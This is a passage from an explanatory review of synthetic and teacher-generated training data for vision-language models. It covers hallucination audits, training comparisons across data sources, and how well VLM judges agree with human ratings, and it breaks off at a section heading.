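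This can remove true claims as well as false ones. In one description of a girl reading in a living room, it removed a bird "perched near the top of the scene". A model wouldn't normally invent a bird in a living room, so the bird may have come from one of COCO's bounding boxes. A stricter threshold of 0.9 hardly reduced students' hallucinations any further, but their score on MME, a yes-or-no test of perception and reasoning, fell from 1,207 to 739.

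MiniGPT-4 was also one of the three VLMs that checked the data, so the repair may have helped it partly by deleting things it could not detect, whether or not they were in the images. But mPLUG-Owl, a VLM that was not used for checking, also improved. Its share of sentences with an invented object fell from 32.6% to 22.2%.

For the last row of the table, the researchers pasted objects into photographs of scenes where they rarely appear and added a sentence mentioning them. This weakens the link between things that often appear together, such as roads and cars. It reduced all three types of error slightly further.

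### Which objects VLMs invent

If students pick up associations from their training data, the objects they invent should be common ones. Li, Du and colleagues tested this on four VLMs. For each image, they worked out what fraction of the invented objects were among the k most frequent in COCO, and averaged the fractions over n images:

HR@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ (invented objects in image i that are among the top k) / (all invented objects in image i)

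The top ten object types made up 46% of the objects LLaVA hallucinated (its HR@10), and the share for the other three VLMs was between 42% and 55%. If VLMs hallucinated all 80 types equally often, the share would be 12.5%. In images with a dining table, 56% of the objects LLaVA hallucinated were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

The pattern is strong, but it doesn't show that the instruction data is the cause. The researchers counted objects in COCO rather than in the instruction sets, because most of those sets use COCO's photographs. The pattern could also come from ordinary text, from which a language model learns that tables go with chairs before it sees any image.

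The same team based a test called POPE on this finding. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", half of them about absent objects. The absent objects are random, common, or often found with objects in the picture. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* still used all three kinds in September 2026.

| Correct answers | Random | Popular | Often occur together |
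|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% |

InstructBLIP's scores fall from left to right, which is the clearest sign that associations mislead these models. LLaVA has a simpler problem, which is that it answered "yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions. A model that always says "yes" scores 50%.

Two years later, some of the same researchers ran a more direct test. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO training photographs and asked whether that object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later version of LLaVA, correctly answered "yes" for 95% of the original photographs but "no" for only 49% of the altered ones. Some of these errors are understandable, because a familiar setting can suggest what is behind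 the patch.

However, the models seem to have had the necessary information. A simple classifier using vectors from deep inside the language model was right about roughly 95% of the altered images, compared with 81% for the models' own answers. The researchers attribute most of the errors to the final layer, which turns those vectors into words. For instance, when a picture contained a remote control, that layer made "TV" and "laptop" more likely even though neither was there. Retraining only this layer, about 2% of the parameters, reduced hallucination.

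### Adding questions about absent things

LLaVA tends to answer "yes", probably because its training data contains few questions about things that aren't in the image. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, built the LRV-Instruction dataset to supply such questions. GPT-4 wrote over 400,000 examples, again without seeing the images, but from richer descriptions that typically covered 21 regions of each image. Some instructions deliberately mention an absent object, give a real object the wrong attributes, or get a fact wrong, and the answer corrects the mistake. The researchers also limited answers to 30 words to give GPT-4 less room to add things.

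Ten annotators checked 500 examples against the images. They found 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable. The other 15% of answers failed a fairly lenient standard, even with better descriptions and short answers.

Training on this data raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on MME questions whose answer is "no" from 55% to 78%, and on "yes" questions from 62% to 69%. MiniGPT-4 improved from 54% to 68% on "no" questions and from 53% to 58% on "yes" questions. Since accuracy rose on both kinds of question, the models had not simply switched from one default answer to another. But the balance of the data matters. A model trained only on misleading instructions got just 10% of ordinary ones right.

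Yu and colleagues obtained less favourable results when they compared LRV-Instruction with their own repaired version of LLaVA's data. MiniGPT-4 scored 64.4% on POPE's random questions after training on LRV-Instruction, compared with 75.1% after training on LLaVA's unrepaired data and 79.1% on the repaired version. But when the model wrote free descriptions, training on LRV-Instruction cut the share of sentences with an invented object from 35.0% to 24.9%. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result suggests that the benefit for yes-or-no questions depends on the student model and the training setup. In their examples, the LRV-trained model's descriptions also tend to be brief and general, which is a drawback of training on short answers.

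### Teachers that see the image

A teacher model that receives the photograph itself has to infer less about what it shows. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, December 2025) describes 5,000 training examples based on COCO photographs. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote captions for the photographs. GPT-4 then used the captions to write questions and answers, along with an instruction about format, such as using only lowercase letters.

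The researchers inspected 100 examples by hand. The question and answer fitted the image in 95, the answer followed the format instruction in 83, and more than 80 passed both checks. One of the five that did not fit the image asked about two horses pulling a carriage. With a sample of 100, the true share that fit the image could plausibly be from 89% to 98%.

Shiono and colleagues had people check whole examples, while Yu and colleagues had models check sentence by sentence. The gap between this 5% error rate and the 32.6% for LLaVA's data therefore doesn't show that letting the generating model see the images removed most of the errors.

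Saito and colleagues offer a better comparison because crowd workers and reviewers applied one standard to several models, labelling about 104,000 sentences that VLMs had written about images. GPT-5 made an error in 6.5% of its sentences, while the ShareGPT4V project's captioning model, which was trained on GPT-4V's captions, made one in 26.6%. Both models were given the images, so image access alone does not guarantee accurate data.

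Better teachers also make errors that are harder to find. GPT-5-mini would score a correct sentence above an incorrect one about 82% of the time if the ShareGPT4V model wrote both, but only 64% of the time if GPT-5 did. Many of the remaining errors concern colour, texture and other attributes. Saito and colleagues recommend using strong VLMs to filter training data, but models are poor at checking their own work. Llama-4 was worse at finding errors in its own captions than in GPT-4o's, even though GPT-5 found errors more easily in Llama-4's.

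Some developers now train the teacher to hallucinate less. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent (2025) did this in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*. They started with captions from GPT-4o, which could see the images. These still contained many hallucinations, so human reviewers checked them and kept about 43,000. The team trained Qwen2-VL-7B on those captions, had it write eight captions for each new image, and used a critic model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the model to make the best caption more probable relative to the worst. On a test set, the share of captions without any false detail rose from 48.3% to 77.9%.

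| Caption set | Details per caption | False details | Captions with no false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion-120M | 2.6 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Tencent's captions for the Recap-DataComp-1B images | 6.6 | 5.6% | 73.3% |

The first and third rows have nearly the same share of error-free captions, but CapsFusion reaches that share because its captions contain little information. GPT-4o checked the captions for all of these figures. It will have missed some errors, since its own captions needed human correction, but this is unlikely to explain a fall in false details from 24.9% to 5.6% on the same images.

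### Error rates in the data and in the student

An audit measures how often the training text is wrong, and the student's error rate can differ. In the study by Yu and colleagues, repairing the data cut the share of sentences with invented objects by 70% in the data itself, but by only 44% in MiniGPT-4's descriptions and 32% in mPLUG-Owl's. A student's errors also come from its language model's tendencies and its image encoder's limits, which repairing the data does not change.

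Later training can matter as much as the audited data. Zhang and colleagues trained one VLM on 20 million web captions and another on 20 million captions of their own. Initially, 68% of the captions that the web-trained model wrote were free of false details, compared with 74% for the other model. After both models received the same light round of instruction tuning, the figures were 39% and 72%.

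The clearest evidence comes from *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024), which trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on detailed captions written by people and, separately, on captions that Google's Gemini wrote for the same images. Annotators checked each trained model's statements against the pictures and judged 33.4% false after training on the human captions, compared with 19.3% after training on Gemini's. The sample was small, about 175 statements per model, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance alone. The model therefore did worse with the human captions, which the researchers consider more detailed and reliable.

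They suggest that the human captions include too many details that a small VLM can't make out. To test this, they quizzed the student on each caption and had Gemini remove the details it kept getting wrong or make them vaguer, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". False statements fell to 17.1% with the human captions and 15.8% with Gemini's, but the students' descriptions also covered less of what was in the pictures.

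A control experiment casts doubt on part of this explanation. By an automatic measure, the share of false statements fell from 47.2% to 33.7% when the researchers removed details beyond the student model's knowledge, and to 34.7% when they removed details at random. Most of the improvement in that comparison therefore seems to come from having the student give fewer details, whichever ones are left out.

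## Training experiments that change the source of the data

The comparison of human captions with Gemini's is one of many experiments in which researchers train the same kind of student model on data from different sources. These experiments directly measure how the data affects the student, which an audit can't do. But the effect of the source is hard to isolate, because data from a new source usually also has longer answers, different kinds of question or different images. When GPT-4 wrote the new data, tests with fixed answers and ratings by people are safer evidence than scores from GPT-4.

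### Letting the teacher see the image

In late 2023, two groups used GPT-4V to replace parts of LLaVA's training data. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V 110,000 COCO photographs with labelled boxes from LVIS, which annotated the same photographs in finer categories. GPT-4V wrote the 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions that make up LVIS-Instruct4V. Its samples average more words for colour, position, number, size, material and shape than LLaVA's, though longer answers alone would explain some of the difference.

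The team then retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the new conversations in place of LLaVA's 158,000 samples. They kept the architecture, batch size, image resolution, training schedule and the rest of the training data the same.

| Test | Scored by | 7B, LLaVA's data | 7B, GPT-4V's data | 13B, LLaVA's data | 13B, GPT-4V's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | GPT-4 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
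| MM-Vet | GPT-4 | 30.5 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| MMBench | Fixed answers | 64.3 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| SEED-Bench | Fixed answers | 58.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| MME | Fixed answers | 1,511 | 1,473 | 1,531 | 1,572 |
| VizWiz | Fixed answers | 50.0 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 51.4 |
| POPE | Fixed answers | 85.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 85.3 |

Scores on the two tests that GPT-4 grades rose by 4 to 7 points. On the nine tests with fixed answers, including the five in the table, six scores rose and three fell for each model size, mostly by small amounts. Four of the nine, including MME and VizWiz, rose for one model size and fell for the other, so much of the change is probably noise.

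The type of data changed along with GPT-4V's access to the images. LLaVA's set includes long descriptions and reasoning questions, while the replacement consisted only of conversations. Putting LLaVA's data back and adding GPT-4V's descriptions lowered the 13B model's LLaVA-Bench score from 76.7 to 71.3 and its MM-Vet score from 40.2 to 37.4. Yet seven of the nine fixed-answer scores rose, with VizWiz going from 51.4 to 57.2. A higher score from GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to whether the student has become better at reading images, and it could also reflect preference leakage.

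In *ShareGPT4V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) concentrated on captions. They collected 100,000 images, half from COCO and the rest from other sources, including images of artworks and landmarks. They wrote a prompt for each source, asking GPT-4V for detail but telling it to describe only what it could determine confidently. Its captions averaged 942 characters, compared with 609 for LLaVA's descriptions. For a photograph of a railway platform, GPT-4V quoted the text of two warning signs that none of COCO's five captions mentions.

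The researchers first replaced LLaVA's 23,000 descriptions, which make up 3.5% of the instruction data for LLaVA-1.5, with the same number of these captions. The 7B model's score rose from 64.3 to 66.8 on MMBench, from 66.2 to 66.7 on SEED-Bench and from 1,511 to 1,542 on MME. Some of this gain came from the images, since captions of pictures from several sources helped more than captions of COCO photographs alone.

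For a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a captioning model on GPT-4V's 100,000 captions and used it to write 1.2 million more, which took about 44 days of computing on one A100 processor. When ten volunteers compared the two models' captions for 100 images, they preferred GPT-4V's 38.2% of the time and the new model's 35.3%, and otherwise found them comparable. The researchers then pretrained LLaVA-1.5 twice on the same 558,000 images, once with short captions from BLIP and once with captions from their own model.

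| Captions for the same 558,000 images | MME | MMBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 1,522 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| Model trained on GPT-4V's captions | 1,540 | 68.3 | 68.9 |

This is better evidence that a teacher with access to the image can improve what a student perceives. Scores rose on all three tests, which have fixed answers, even though this captioning model made an error in about a quarter of its sentences in the audit by Saito and colleagues. But the new captions were roughly 15 times as long as BLIP's, so the gains may come from having more detailed captions, whatever their source. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare GPT-4's captions with equally detailed ones written by people.

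### Style and knowledge

Alpaca's false statements had suggested that students copy a teacher's style more easily than its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, also with text, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online, and varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

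The students learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before this training and 81% of the time after 150 million tokens of it. When ChatGPT was asked the same question again, it gave a list 83% of the time. But on tests of general knowledge, coding and factual recall, the students did no better than LLaMA without this training, and sometimes did worse. In one example, a student's explanation of a machine learning algorithm was as confident and well organised as ChatGPT's, but completely wrong.

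The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

With data aimed at this one task, the 13B student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying a particular skill is feasible, but broadly matching ChatGPT would take an impractical amount of data or a better base model.

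Their contrast between style and knowledge is less clear than it looks. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with a short answer, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for facts it knows. The 6,000 targeted examples also taught students to answer in a few words. Format could therefore explain some of the fall from 20 to 15 and some of the rise to 27. The researchers attribute the falls partly to a conflict between conversational training and the tests.

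Crowd workers had missed the factual errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs. Using GPT-4 as the judge would therefore not have exposed the problem.

Gudibande and colleagues suggested that VLMs trained on OpenAI's output might fail in the same way. In *Vision-Flan*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this. They trained a VLM with LLaVA's architecture on 1.66 million examples of 187 tasks, taken from human-labelled academic datasets, and then on 1,000 random samples from LLaVA's GPT-4 data.

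| Training data | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | MMBench | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled tasks | 38.5 | 33.4 | 69.8 | 1,538 | 85.9 |
| The same, then 1,000 GPT-4 samples | 78.3 | 38.0 | 67.6 | 1,491 | 86.1 |

Training on 1,000 GPT-4 samples doubled the model's score on LLaVA-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, but slightly lowered its scores on MMBench and MME. So few examples can't have doubled the model's visual ability. The model had learned to give short answers from the academic data, and the GPT-4 samples taught it to write more, much as adding a small number of descriptions and reasoning samples had raised LLaVA's own score. Using more than 1,000 samples brought the LLaVA-Bench score back down and made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether an absent object was in the image.

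Xu and colleagues treat LLaVA-Bench as a measure of human preference, but GPT-4 assigns its scores, so their experiment does not show that people would like the second model twice as much. People would probably prefer it somewhat, since one-word answers are unhelpful in conversation. *ALLaVA* (2024) makes this complaint about the human answers in Vision-Flan, some of which are not even complete sentences, and argues that a model should polish or rewrite them.

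The claim about style therefore carries over to VLMs rather well when the data comes from text-only GPT-4, which could add little visual information. The situation is different when the teacher sees the image. In text-only imitation, a question such as who sang a particular song contains no clue to the answer, so the student has to memorise each fact separately. But when a VLM trains on the caption "a green train at Platform 2", the image shows the green paint and the sign. The model can learn to connect their appearance with the words, and then use that skill on other pictures. This would explain why better captions raised ShareGPT4V's scores on fixed-answer tests, while more ChatGPT conversations didn't help Gudibande's student models.

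### Captions that people spoke aloud

*Molmo and PixMo*, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, adds the missing comparison with data from people. Annotators asked to type detailed captions are slow, tend to mention only a few prominent things, and can paste in text from a VLM. The project instead had them describe each image aloud for at least 60 seconds, later 90, while answering seven set questions. The recordings also served as proof that no VLM had written the description. Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model turned the transcripts into a tidy caption.

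This produced captions for 712,000 images. The captions averaged 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO's. For questions and answers, an annotator chose an image and wrote a question. A text-only language model then drafted an answer from the text visible in the image and a caption by a model trained on the spoken descriptions. The annotator accepted the draft or explained what was wrong and asked for another. Annotators also clicked on objects for 2.3 million questions, which taught the model to count by pointing to each object in turn.

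The largest Molmo model, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 81.2 on 11 benchmarks with fixed answers, ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B at 79.4 and GPT-4o at 78.5. About 870 people also gave over 325,000 ratings comparing answers from 27 models. Molmo-72B came second with an Elo rating of 1077, two points behind GPT-4o. It did worse on Chatbot Arena, where it ranked below several proprietary models. The project's own question set included many requests to count things or describe images, which Molmo does well. On MMMU, a test that requires more reasoning, Molmo-72B scored 54.1 and GPT-4o scored 69.1.

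These rankings compare whole systems, which also differ in size, language model and other respects, so the project's experiments with a 7B model are better evidence about the captions.

| Captions in training | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No PixMo captions | 74.9 |
| ShareGPT captions by GPT-4V and GPT-4o, 158,000 other images | 74.9 |
| Spoken descriptions, 178,000 images | 76.3 |
| Spoken descriptions, 712,000 images | 76.9 |
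| GPT-4o's captions of the same 712,000 images | 77.5 |

A student trained on GPT-4o's captions did slightly better on the benchmarks than one trained on annotators' spoken descriptions of the same images. People rated the two about equally, at 1018 and 1014 respectively. The student trained on spoken descriptions scored higher on a captioning test, 54.1 to 52.9. With images and training fixed, it made little difference whether people or a strong VLM wrote the captions.

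The choice of images seems to have mattered more. The ShareGPT captions also came from strong OpenAI models, but they did not raise the average score. Spoken descriptions of a similar number of PixMo images raised it by 1.4 points. PixMo's images cover about 70 topics, from street signs to blurry photographs. The two caption sets also differ in wording and format, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

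The human ratings also support the complaint about short academic answers. A version whose instruction data came only from academic datasets averaged 72.5 on the benchmarks, 4.4 points below the standard model, but people preferred it in just 17% of the direct comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

In *SynthVLM*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) replaced the photographs instead of the captions. They selected a million good captions, generated an image for each, and kept the 100,000 pairs that scored best for image quality and for how well the image matched the caption. Models pretrained on these pairs beat LLaVA, which used 558,000 pairs, on most tests. This suggests that a close match between image and text can make up for a much smaller dataset, even when the images are artificial.

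Clark and colleagues used spoken descriptions again in 2026, this time for video. Their captions average 924 words, compared with 547 in LLaVA-Video-178K, an earlier dataset with GPT-written captions. In over 105,000 human ratings, their 8B Molmo2 model scored 1057, about level with Qwen3-VL-8B at 1054 and ahead of GPT-5 at 1031. On the benchmarks, however, GPT-5 averaged 70.6 and Molmo2 63.1. Molmo2 was weakest on long videos, which the researchers attributed to limited computing power and a lack of open training data for videos over ten minutes.

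### Synthetic data from open models

Using open models as teachers is a faster way to avoid proprietary ones than recording speech. In *PerceptionLM*, Cho, Madotto and colleagues (2025) at Meta generated 66.1 million synthetic samples this way. They used Llama 3, whose parameters are public, to caption images and video frames, and a text-only model to turn captions, visible text and other information into questions and answers. An early version of PerceptionLM also captioned the videos.

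The researchers trained students of several sizes and tested them after every two million samples. Errors fell with the amount of computing used in training, following a power law:

error = (β × compute)^α

Here β is a constant, and a more negative α means errors fall faster. The right-hand column of the table follows from the formula.

| Type of test | α | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
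|---|---|---|
| Text, charts and documents | −0.20 | 37% |
| General video questions | −0.15 | 29% |
| Natural images | −0.11 | 22% |
| Hard video questions | −0.03 | 7% |

The hard questions are about things like the direction of a movement, the moment an event begins, or details in a long video. At this rate, halving the error on them would take about ten billion times the compute, compared with about a hundred times for general video questions. Cho and colleagues suspect that the models and data used to produce the synthetic samples lack the relevant knowledge. For example, the caption "a man paints a fence" doesn't help answer whether the strokes were vertical. The trend doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the extra compute also came from larger models and more detailed input, and the mix included 6.5 million human-labeled public samples.

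To fill the gap, the team collected 2.9 million new samples with human labels. For most of these, a model proposed a question and an answer about a short clip, and a person watched the clip and corrected the answer if necessary. For the rest, people marked a moving object and described what it did and when. The next table shows what each kind of data added to a 3B model.

| Training data | Text in images | Fine-grained video, existing tests | Place and time in video | Fine-grained video, the team's own test |
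|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 76.0 | 42.2 | 50.6 | 39.7 |
| Plus synthetic data | 84.0 | 48.8 | 56.1 | 49.8 |
| Plus synthetic data and new human labels | 83.7 | 50.2 | 64.3 | 63.6 |

Synthetic data improved scores in every column, including the harder video tests. The human labels then added 13.8 points on the team's own test but only 1.4 points on five existing tests of fine-grained video understanding, and they did not improve the reading of text in images. The new data helped most on tests that resembled it, just as ChatGPT's 6,000 factual questions had helped most on a factual test. The team did not try a synthetic set covering the same new tasks, so it is unclear how much of the benefit required human labour.

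The 8B PerceptionLM was competitive with open-weight models of its size on most image and video tests. Like Molmo, it scored lower on MMMU, where it got 46.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 58.6. The Molmo researchers attribute their model's result to a lack of training data for advanced reasoning. Proprietary teachers may be one convenient source of such data, although the models compared here also started from different language models.

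### Does a stronger teacher produce a stronger student?

Recent experiments vary the teacher's size and keep the student the same. Most do not train the student on pre-written text. In on-policy distillation, for example, the student writes its own answer, the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes and much more information per token than pre-written text does.

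*VOLD* (2025) used this method to transfer reasoning from text-only language models to a 3B VLM. Replacing a 4B teacher with an 8B one raised the student's score from 53.7 to 55.2 on MMStar and from 43.0 to 45.0 on LogicVista. A 14B teacher gave similar results to the 8B teacher on some tasks, which the researchers attribute to the student's limited capacity. But *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a 2B student continued to improve with teachers of up to 32B. When training also included checked corrections of visual mistakes, a student with a 4B teacher outscored one trained by the standard method with an 8B teacher, by 5.2 points on mathematical reasoning and 3.2 on general tests.

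Larger teachers also helped in *CompoDistill* (2025), where the student learns to copy the teacher's attention, the weights that determine which parts of the input influence each step. The exception is *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025), a study of distilling image encoders, where in several cases a larger or better teacher did not improve the student.

Together, these results favour stronger teachers, up to a limit that depends on the student and the method. They apply only indirectly to data like LLaVA's, because a developer who buys text from a proprietary model usually can't get its full token probabilities or attention.

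### Relying on proprietary teachers

Using a proprietary teacher can save a lot of human annotation. The Molmo project collected 1.3 million spoken descriptions of at least a minute each, or more than 21,000 hours of speech. GPT-4o's captions for the same images worked about as well. Gudibande and colleagues are sceptical of imitation, but they think it is a good way to save on annotation when the base model is already strong. Their student models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

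Training on a proprietary model's output can create legal problems. The Alpaca team at Stanford barred commercial use of their model in 2023, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its output to develop competing models. Gudibande and colleagues also ask, without answering, whether open-source developers should make progress by "stealing" what companies have built. Avoiding proprietary VLMs doesn't necessarily remove the legal problem. Claude drafted answers for Molmo2 from written captions, and a restriction on using a model's output could apply even if the model never saw the video.

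Cho and colleagues worry more about the effect on research. If a new VLM improves on a benchmark after training on a proprietary model's answers, its design may be better, or the teacher may have trained on the benchmark's questions or on private data collected to resemble them. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. Heavy use of such teachers also hides which kinds of training data the field lacks, because the teacher's answers make up for the missing data. One such gap became visible when PerceptionLM, which was trained without a proprietary teacher, saw its progress stall on hard video questions.

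This argument has merit, but open models solve only part of the problem. Anyone can download Llama 3 and rerun the process that generated PerceptionLM's data, but they can't inspect all of Llama 3's training data because Meta hasn't released all of it. Molmo's approach goes further for captions, because people describe the images, but it also uses language models to clean up transcripts and draft answers.

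The developers of most leading open-weight VLMs have taken neither route. Clark and colleagues list Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, GLM-4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5 among the models released with their parameters but not their training data, so it is often impossible to tell which stronger models helped produce that data. Academic work is more transparent, and much of it still builds on GPT-4's output from 2023. For example, *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (February 2026) tested a new data-selection method on LLaVA-1.5's instruction set and on a version of that set with ShareGPT4V's captions.

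## Tests of judges against human ratings and altered inputs

In several of the training experiments, a student model's score rose sharply on tests graded by GPT-4 but barely changed on tests with fixed answers. Researchers mainly study what such a judge responds to by comparing its verdicts with people's, or by changing its input and checking whether the verdict changes only when it should.

### Measures of agreement

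Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. Without ties, random guessing gives 50%. When the judge scores answers, researchers usually report the correlation between its scores and people's, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, compares only how the judge and people rank the answers.

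Chance-corrected agreement removes the matches that two raters would produce by luck. Cohen's kappa is the usual version:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each choose between two answers and pick each position about half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. Agreement on 91% of pairs then gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.82.

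A high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct relative score. If a judge adds one point to every answer's score, its correlation with people's scores stays the same. But the relative score of a candidate with 6 points against a reference with 8 rises from 75% (6/8) to 78% (7/9).

### Scores, pairs and rankings

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for VLMs as judges. The researchers took 4,414 instructions about images from 14 datasets and collected about 17,000 answers from six VLMs. Six of the researchers judged the answers, and the VLMs then did the same three tasks: scoring an answer from 1 to 5, choosing between two answers or declaring a tie, and ranking several answers.

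| Judge | Scores (correlation) | Pairs, with ties | Pairs, without ties | Rankings (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.304 | 50.9% | 61.5% | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.184 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 43.8% | 64.4% | 0.486 |

The last column measures how many changes it takes to turn the judge's ranking into the human one, relative to the ranking's length. GPT-4V did best on all three tasks, and it was better at comparing pairs than at giving scores. Gemini gave most answers about 4 points, which leaves little variation to compare with people's scores.

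Agreement also depended heavily on the subject. With ties excluded, GPT-4V matched people on 92.2% of pairs about AI-generated images but only 64.7% of pairs from ScienceQA. An average across datasets is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do on a particular kind of question.

Measured agreement also depends on how researchers consult people. On ten of the datasets, GPT-4V made the same choice as the annotators in 68.3% of pairs, counting ties. When annotators instead looked at GPT-4V's verdict and said whether they agreed, they agreed 79.3% of the time, so people evidently accept some verdicts they wouldn't have reached themselves.

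The results are not very stable. The *LLaVA-Critic* team reran GPT-4V with the benchmark's own code and got a correlation on scores of 0.424 rather than 0.490, and an accuracy on pairs without ties of 71.7% rather than 77.3%. GPT-4V's verdicts also varied from run to run. When Chen and colleagues repeated each judgment six times, more than half of the six verdicts matched for only 67.5% of pairs.

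In a side experiment on a 10% sample, GPT-4V received either a written description of the image or no information about it. The description helped with scoring, raising the correlation with human ratings from 0.299 to 0.435. It made little difference on pairs without ties, where GPT-4V agreed with people 87.8% of the time with the description and 86.8% without it. The sample was small, and GPT-4V returned verdicts for only 355 of the 425 pairs when it had no visual information. Even so, the result suggests that it could usually guess which answer people preferred from the text alone.

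### The reward benchmarks

Most later benchmarks use pairs. Researchers call them reward benchmarks because developers also use judges to supply the reward in training. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes VL-RewardBench as 1,247 pairs that cover general questions, hallucination and reasoning. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 public samples in six areas, including safety and knowledge. MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 samples, but it also measures how often a judge gets every pair for a question right.

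*Learning What Matters* (2026) gives accuracies on VL-RewardBench for two general VLMs and two models that developers trained as judges, Skywork-VL-Reward and VL-MDR.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward (7B) | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 73.0 |
| VL-MDR (7B) | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

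On the hallucination pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B picked the wrong answer about four times in five, far worse than guessing. This is partly because the benchmark's developers kept only pairs that several small models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, got wrong. But the 72B model also did worse than chance, so judges seem to favor something in the hallucinated answers.

Training can reverse this. The best judge in *Rationale Matters* scored 75.2% on VL-RewardBench overall and 93.1% on that benchmark's hallucination pairs. It scored 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, at least 13 points above every proprietary model in the comparison.

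A high rank on these benchmarks doesn't necessarily make a judge useful, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found. They left Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only a small scoring formula on top of it. The formula averages the vectors for the answer's tokens in one of the model's middle layers and multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight:

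score = w · (average vector of the answer's tokens)

The training data paired captions from the web with copies in which a fact was changed or the text was otherwise spoiled. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The formula had to give the original a higher score. With the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, this judge beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench and matched it on two other benchmarks.

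The team then trained two versions on different halves of the altered captions. They had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucination. Another version, retrained on the errors of the model whose answers it would judge, scored lower on every reward benchmark but reduced hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR when it chose the best of several captions. In contrast, Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for judges that write out their verdicts, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlates above 0.9 with how well they select answers to the hard academic questions in MMMU-Pro.

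Newer benchmarks test judges on harder tasks. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), Skywork-VL-Reward scored 69.0 on VL-RewardBench and 74.2 on Multimodal RewardBench, but when it had to pick the best of four answers, it scored only 52.9 for images and 46.7 for videos, where guessing would score 25. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 VLMs on whether they could tell if an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Of the attempts, 43% succeeded and 57% failed, so a judge that always answered "failure" would be right 57% of the time. *OSReward* therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, which would be 50% for that judge.

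### Why agreement varies so much

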